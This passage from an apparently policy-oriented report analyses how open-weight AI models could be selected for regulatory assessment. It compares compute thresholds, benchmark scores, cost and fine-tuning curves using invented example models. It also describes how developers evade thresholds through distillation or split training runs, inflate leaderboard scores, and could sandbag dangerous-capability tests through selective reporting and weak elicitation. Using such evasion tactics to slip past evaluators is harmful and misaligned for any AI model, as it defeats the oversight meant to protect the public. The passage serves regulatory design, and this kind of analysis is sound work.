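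Developers can also exploit unclear definitions. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* notes that no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and that estimates typically cover only the final pretraining run. Suppose that run took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, reinforcement learning took 1.5 × 10²⁴ and generating synthetic data took 10²⁴. The usual method gives 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the EU's cumulative count gives 1.05 × 10²⁵. If a law doesn't specify which method to use, a developer can truthfully report the lower figure.

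A company could also exploit the gap in SB 53's definitions by dividing a model's training between two subsidiaries, each of which uses less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law already adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, and adding up their compute as well would close this loophole. It wouldn't cover two separately owned companies that made the same arrangement by contract.

A teacher model's compute is even easier to leave out. Pistillo and Villalobos imagine a developer that trains an "incognito" teacher above the threshold, never releases it, and distills a smaller model from it. They estimate that distillation cuts training compute roughly tenfold, so a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could produce a student trained with 3 × 10²⁴, less than a third of the EU threshold. Developers also distill models because small ones are cheaper to run, so a hidden teacher doesn't prove an intention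 to avoid the law.

The trick works only if regulators don't check for models that stay inside the company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that no existing regime can independently confirm that developers have disclosed every relevant training run or haven't spread one across reporting boundaries.

Developers can also stay below a threshold by training less and using more computation at inference. Pistillo and Villalobos think this may be too expensive to be attractive, because it raises the cost of every request. But the added cost mainly deters companies that host their own models. When a developer publishes weights, the people who download them pay for the extra computation.

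### Choosing which scores to publish

The best evidence of gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for AI models. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method then turns the votes into a score for each model.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It found that a few companies could test many unreleased versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 in March 2025, just before releasing Llama 4. The study found no private versions from academic laboratories.

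Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because every score includes some luck. The same model, submitted twice, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. With that margin, the best of 27 identical versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

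These experiments are more useful than the paper's simulation. The paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

Chatbot Arena replied that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. But a company that chose its model because of a lucky score still benefits from the luck, unless the leaderboard rescores the model with new votes.

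Developers can also train a model on the kind of question a test uses. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, keeping the total amount of fine-tuning fixed. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its performance on other tasks improved little. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. That is a reason to read their criticism of rivals with some care, but it matters less for experiments on their own models.

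Meta's open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the LMArena leaderboard in April 2025. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version people could download ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said it was updating its policies and that Meta should have made the customization clearer.

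heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and that Meta had labeled this one "Experimental". On those facts, Meta arranged a good score and explained it badly, which isn't quite misreporting.

The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests. LeCun had also said he had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models after the first Llama, so he may not have seen this himself. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

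The companies in all these cases wanted high scores, but a developer facing a release limit would want low scores on dangerous skills and could use similar methods to get them. For example, it could run several tests and report only the lowest result. If a model's true accuracy is 52% and each test has 107 new questions, the lowest of ten results will average about 45%.

The developer could also choose tests on which its model does badly, since a model like Beam can lead on one biology test and come near the bottom on another. Or it could give the model poor tools and too few attempts. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from honest but weak elicitation.

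Commercial pressure limits some of this gaming. A company that sells its model as an excellent programmer can't easily tell a regulator that it programs badly. But few customers choose a model for its virology score, so a developer loses little by making that score look low.

### Rivals, prices and claims about training

There is much less evidence that developers have manipulated the other indicators, but the incentives are similar.

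A developer that has to show its model adds little risk can compare it with a rival that scores higher. Beam, for example, scored 4.4 points below GLM-5.2 on the virology questions but 1.5 points above Kimi K3. The developer could also give the rival better tools than it gives its own model. Or it could divide one large improvement into several small releases and use its own previous model as the reference each time. A regulator could prevent most of this by choosing the reference models itself and keeping them fixed for a year, although the list would soon be out of date.

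List prices can make a model look more expensive to misuse than it is. Someone who downloads the weights pays for chips and electricity, whatever the developer charges for its hosted version. If a model costs $0.50 per million tokens to run and the developer charges $10, an estimate based on the list price will be 20 times too high. Other hosting companies would soon undercut that price, but only after the weights were public. Testers can avoid this by measuring the cost of running the model on rented chips.

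Developers have an incentive to run weak fine-tuning trials because they cost less than good ones and give more reassuring results. In the earlier example, a developer that spent only $100 fine-tuning Model B would report a hazardous-biology score of 52%. That figure would be accurate but misleading, because spending $1,000 would raise the score to 61%, above the level that worried the regulator.

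Claims about filtering are the easiest to invent, because making one takes no effort and few people can check it. By the inequality above, even a small benefit would make a false claim worthwhile.

### What the remedies would cost

Cumulative counting makes it pointless to leave out a stage of training or move it to another company, provided the regulator can get the records. The main burden on developers is keeping those records, including records of work done by others. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that a strict count would also include fine-tuning for safety, which could give a developer just below the threshold a reason to do less of it. Their 15% allowance for fine-tuning would avoid this, but it would give developers another limit to stay under.

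The lower threshold that Pistillo and Villalobos suggest for distilled models would have covered a manageable number of developers at the end of 2024, when fewer than 20 organizations had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10²⁴. But cheap distillation could bring many more developers within its scope.

Using several indicators helps if a high value on any of them triggers scrutiny, because the developer then has to lower them all. If the rule applies only to models that meet every condition, as President Biden's 2023 order did, the developer only has to lower the indicator that is easiest to lower. However, triggering scrutiny on any single indicator produces more false alarms. If each indicator wrongly flags 5% of 990 harmless models, one indicator produces about 50 false alarms, while three independent indicators produce about 141.

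To stop developers from hiding unwelcome results, regulators could require them to register each test in advance and report every score. Singh and colleagues propose similar rules for Chatbot Arena. They would ban companies from withdrawing scores and limit each company to a fixed number of private versions at a time, such as three. Developers would lose some freedom to experiment privately, and regulators would have to read many more results.

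Unannounced tests work well for hosted models because testers can use them like any other customer. Open models have to be tested before their weights are released, so the developer will know about the test. The questions can still be a surprise, but testers need to keep them private and run the model on their own machines, since a developer hosting the test could record them. Based on METR's estimate for the Virology Capabilities Test, a new set of questions would cost about $0.4 million, and testers would have to replace it if it leaked.

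Testers can also guard against a switch like the one with Llama 4 by publishing a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. This takes almost no effort and lets anyone who downloads the model check that it is the one that was tested.

Outside auditors could check a developer's claims against its confidential records. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so a determined developer might still fool its auditors.

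Audits also require a developer to share trade secrets, and an auditor that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose preventing companies from shopping for a favorable auditor, requiring a waiting period before people move between auditing and developer jobs, and finding other ways to pay for audits. The French study suggests a cheaper check, comparing reported compute with records kept for other purposes, such as cloud bills or a data center's electricity records.

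The power to designate models below a threshold, which the European Commission has, works against legal avoidance too. If q is the probability of designation, avoidance pays only if:

(1 − q) × cost of the duty > cost of avoidance + expected penalty

In the earlier example, the duty costs $6 million and cutting the run short costs $1 million, so a developer still saves money by avoiding the duty unless q is above 83%. Occasional designations would therefore deter few developers. Using the power often would require many more staff and make honest developers less sure, before training, which duties they would face.

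Designation also has to happen before the weights are public. A regulator could require a few weeks' notice before anyone published a model trained with more than a tenth of the compute threshold. At the EU's threshold, the rule would have covered every open model in the earlier comparison except Llama-3 8B. The rule would delay some harmless releases, but few developers would cut their training compute by nine tenths to avoid sending a notice.

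## Four example models judged by every indicator

A model can exceed the threshold for one indicator and be far below the threshold for another. The four models below and all their scores and prices are invented, but each model resembles a kind that developers already publish.

- **Model A** is a small dense model. Its developer distilled it from a frontier model and concentrated on hacking.
- **Model B** is a large mixture-of-experts model with ordinary scores.
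- **Model C** is a mid-sized dense model. Its developer says it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data.
- **Model D** is a very large mixture-of-experts model that scores close to the best closed models.

Model D was trained on 40 trillion tokens and the others on 15 trillion each. Testers removed every model's refusals before running the tests. The best model people can already download solves 30% of the hacking tasks in one attempt and answers 55% of the biology questions correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

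| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 8 billion | 700 billion | 70 billion | 1.2 trillion |
| Active parameters | 8 billion | 40 billion | 70 billion | 60 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 7.2 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Hacking tasks solved | 40% | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Hazardous biology questions | 35% | 50% | 30% | 68% |
| Hacking, against the best published model | +10 points | −10 | −5 | +20 |
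| Biology, against the best published model | −20 points | −5 | −25 | +13 |
| Cost per solved hacking task | $0.10 | $1.00 | $1.40 | $1.20 |
| Biology after $10,000 of fine-tuning | 39% | 54% | 48% | 71% |
| Evidence about training data | No filter | No filter | Biology filter, unverified | No filter |

One attempt is assumed to cost half a cent per billion active parameters, or one cent for D because it writes twice as many tokens. An attempt with A therefore costs $0.04, and dividing by its 40% success rate gives $0.10 per success.

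### Why A and B come out in opposite orders

B has almost 90 times as many parameters as A and took five times as much compute to train. Yet A solves twice as many hacking tasks, at a tenth of the cost. A regulator with time to examine only one would pick B if they ranked the models by size or compute, but A if they ranked them by hacking score or cost.

A's compute figure is low partly because it leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. If the teacher took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, A's own training was less than 1% of the combined total. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a tenfold lower threshold for distilled models, but A would still fall below it, because the EU threshold would only drop to 10²⁴ FLOP.

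Small specialists like A already exist. *CT0* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a security model with 4 billion parameters that Alias Robotics distilled from a larger open model. Building it took about 314 chip-hours. It solved 21.1% of the subtasks in a set of hacking challenges, compared with 7.6% for the model it started from and 5.3% for Kolibri-1, an open mixture-of-experts model with 78 billion parameters.

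The comparison with Kolibri-1 is weak evidence, because Mayoral-Vilches attributes that score partly to the software that read the model's answers. Each model also had only one attempt and five steps per subtask, and even Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 29.2% under those limits. The gain over the starting model is more convincing, though the company was testing its own product.

Another security model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 69.1% on a test of knowledge about cyber threats, nearly matching the 69.2% scored by the general-purpose Llama 3.3 70B, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). *Feyospace-v1* (2026) compared models that shared a starting point and found that further training on programming could clearly improve their results on hacking challenges or badly damage them, depending on whether the training examples taught security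 reasoning. Neither parameter count nor pretraining compute can distinguish between such versions.

A's low cost is realistic too. AISI calculated a cost of $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks that both models always solved. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* also found only a weak relation between price and ability among the leading models in its security test.

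The difference between $0.10 and $1.00 matters little when a single success is valuable. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users hadn't yet received into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker willing to pay that much wouldn't choose between A and B on price. Hardware might still affect the choice, since A needs about 4 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter and B needs 350 GB.

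In biology, B scores higher than A but slightly lower than a model people can already download, so B's score is a weak argument for holding it back. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) similarly compared a programming model with comparable models before its release. The model solved 25% of 40 hacking challenges, and the others solved between 17% and 27%.

### Why C and D also divide the indicators

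C has the lowest biology score of the four and the steepest fine-tuning curve, probably because its developer removed material that C can learn quickly once someone supplies it. Spending $10,000 on fine-tuning raises C's score by 18 points, but only to 48%. If the best published model reaches 60% with the same training, an attacker interested in biology would do better to start with that model.

The slope of C's curve is a reason to doubt that the filter's effect will last, but the height of the curve matters more for the release decision. The filter covered only biology, so a reviewer can't use it to judge C's hacking skills.

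D's curve is nearly flat because D starts at 68%, so its flatness is not reassuring. D is expensive to run and needs 600 GB of memory even at 4 bits. Because of such requirements, Tse and colleagues expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, who are also the most likely to succeed at a difficult attack. D is the only one of the four models above the EU compute threshold, and its compute is only 14% of California's threshold.

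Each indicator needs a cut-off to serve as a trigger. The cut-offs below are also invented, except the first two, which come from NTIA's study and EU law.

| Indicator | Trigger for review | Models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | More than 10 billion in total | B, C, D |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | D |
| Hazardous-domain scores | At least 35% in hacking or 60% in biology | A, D |
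| Comparison with published models | Better than the best one in either subject | A, D |
| Cost per solved task | Less than $0.50 | A |
| Fine-tuning curve | A gain of 10 points or more for $10,000 | C |
| Data evidence | No documented filter for hazardous material | A, B, D |

Four indicators flag A and two flag B, but the number of flags can be misleading. Three of A's flags depend on the same hacking test, so a mistake in that test could affect all three.

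### Three rules for deciding which models to assess

Suppose A and D are hazardous and B and C are not, though in practice nobody would know this beforehand. A miss is a hazardous model that its developer publishes without a full assessment. A false alarm is a full assessment of a harmless model.

As in the earlier example, a full assessment costs $200,000 and a short test costs $5,000. Suppose also that the short test covers hacking and biology, that a fine-tuning trial costs $10,000, and that a full assessment always gives the right answer. Parameter count, compute and public statements about data cost nothing to check.

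The price of the short test mostly covers staff time. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) estimates that running the hacking test Cybench cost $1.57 with DeepSeek-R1 and $197 with GPT-4.5, at April 2025 prices. Tests with long tasks cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports a cost of over $2,200 for one pass through a set of programming tasks with the most expensive model it lists.

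The three rules are to review any model that trips an indicator, to screen models cheaply and assess only those the screen flags, and to assess every release. The table includes two versions of each of the first two rules. The last column shows what happens if the short test underrates model A.

| Rule | Fully assessed | Misses | False alarms | Cost | Misses if the short test underrates A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
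| Any of the seven indicators | A, B, C, D | 0 | 2 | $800,000 | 0 |
| Any indicator except parameters and data | A, C, D | 0 | 1 | $635,000 | 0 |
| Compute screen, then assessment | D | 1 | 0 | $200,000 | 1 |
| Short test, then assessment | A, D | 0 | 0 | $420,000 | 1 |
| Assessment of every release | A, B, C, D | 0 | 2 | $800,000 | 0 |

With all seven indicators, the first rule sends every model to a full assessment, so using the indicators gains the regulator nothing. Parameter count and data evidence cause this. Without them, the regulator can clear B, but only after paying for short tests of A, B and C and fine-tuning trials of B and C. Adding a poor indicator to this kind of rule can't cause a miss, but it can send so many models to full assessment that the rule is no longer useful.

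The compute screen is the cheapest but misses A. Lowering its threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP would add B and C to the assessments and triple the cost to $600,000, but would still miss A. Transformer, which defends screening by compute, suggests also covering models with abilities similar to those of models above the threshold, which it admits is "a bit of a fudge". The regulator would have to test A to know that this extra clause applied. Bommasani and colleagues note that the EU's scientific panel can issue alerts about models that the numerical thresholds miss, but the panel would also need some reason to look at A.

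### What the result depends on

The short test does best in the table because it measures A correctly. If it allowed too few steps for each task and A solved 28% instead of 40%, A would look slightly worse than the best published model, and the regulator would clear it. The short test would then catch only D, as the compute screen does, but would cost $20,000 more.

The second version of the any-indicator rule still catches A because a solved task costs only about $0.14, even at a 28% success rate. An advantage of including cost per task is that the rule can catch a cheap model with a mediocre score.

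The regulator could also leave a margin for error. If it assessed every model that came within four points of the best published one, it would catch A at 28% without adding B or C. With a margin of five points, it would have to assess all four.

*PACE* (2026) used small sets of cheap questions to predict how well 14 models would do on four expensive tests of long tasks. The predictions cost less than 1% as much as the full tests, were off by less than four points on average, and put about 85% of pairs of models in the right order. This is impressive for a screen, but it may not be accurate enough to judge release risk, because some errors must be larger than the average and hazardous skills may be harder to predict than the abilities those tests measure.

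If the short test underrated A one time in ten, assessing every release would cost about $400,000 more on average than using the screen. That would be worth paying if missing A did more than $4 million of damage.

Assessing every model is harder to justify when hazardous models are rare. In the earlier pool of 1,000 releases, it would cost $163 million more than assessing only the 159 that the more cautious short test flagged, and would find one more hazardous model.

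There may also be too few testers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist organizations have only a few hundred full-time staff testing the safety of frontier AI. If an assessment took four people five weeks, 1,000 assessments would occupy about 400 people for a year. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a model before release, and often share a single connection with strict usage limits. An open model's developer could at least avoid the usage limits by giving testers a private copy of the weights.

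Assessing only the models with the most compute would be affordable, but it would leave out model A. Kumar and Manning forecast that 6 to 35 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. At $200,000 each, assessing them would cost between $1.2 million and $7 million a year. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by FAR.AI, similarly puts the cost of thorough and timely testing at perhaps millions of dollars a year.

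The short test alone would also fail if C's curve were higher. If $10,000 of fine-tuning took C to 65% in biology, above the 60% that the best published model can reach, C would be hazardous, but the short test would still clear it. The second version of the any-indicator rule would catch C because it includes a fine-tuning trial. Adding such a trial to the short test for all four models would cost $40,000 and catch C too.

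### How published schemes would treat the four models

Toh and Jain propose an any-indicator rule for deciding who may have access to a model. They grade the model on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combination of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Its overall tier is the highest it receives on any of the four. Open weights are suitable for Tier 1 and sometimes for Tier 2, but nobody could freely download a Tier 3 model.

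A and D would probably be in Tier 3, because tests for dangerous abilities carry the most weight at that tier's boundary. Toh and Jain treat compute as "a floor, not a ceiling", so A's small training run wouldn't lower its tier. They also grade autonomy on five levels, and a system that can work for long periods with little supervision moves towards Tier 3 even if its test scores are moderate. But they give no numerical thresholds between tiers, so two regulators could put the same model in different tiers.

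The scheme restricts B more than B's abilities justify. If people have shown they can remove a model's safeguards, the model gets the narrowest access in its tier or moves up a tier until the developer supplies better evidence. Fine-tuning can remove refusals from almost any open model, so this rule would restrict B and many other ordinary models.

Other proposals measure distance from the state of the art. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of tests. D would qualify. So would the leading open models of 2026, which Epoch AI estimates have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Whether B qualifies would depend on its release date, because a model with ordinary scores might be ten or fourteen months behind the frontier.

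Model A would fall outside that definition if its general scores were poor. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their definition can miss systems with dangerous abilities in one area, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, partly does this in *Our mission*. It counts a general-purpose model as frontier if the model outperforms, on either ordinary tests or assessments of high-risk abilities, every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. Model A might qualify through its hacking score, if such a specialized model still counts as general-purpose.

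Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, also prefers a capability-based definition that officials can update, and accepts compute as a workable proxy. Like any threshold that moves with the frontier, such a definition might cover model A this year and exempt an identical one two years later.

Tse and colleagues come closer to covering A, because they compare models with the frontier in the areas that matter for risk. They recommend the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard tests for models that match them, and lighter checks for models well below them. DeepSeek's tiers, as 观察者网 describes them, also apply to each risk area separately, so A would be in L2 for cyberattacks and L1 for biology.

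In deciding whether to release a model, Tse and colleagues consider its abilities, where people will use it, who might misuse it and how well society can withstand the harm. They recommend judging all four together instead of setting a test for each, which lets an assessor consider that far more people can run A than D. It also makes the decision difficult for outsiders to check, and Z.AI, which helped write the framework, publishes open models itself. Their example of a middle course is Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, wider access followed, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

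*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends that developers present their evidence in a release memorandum. It should cover what each group of attackers could use instead, what malicious fine-tuning achieved and which people the release would newly enable. It should also estimate each group's chance of getting the ability with and without the release. For A, this would draw attention to people who own a laptop but couldn't run the best published model. The memorandum should also state what would reopen the decision, although once weights are published, new evidence can affect only later releases and defenses.
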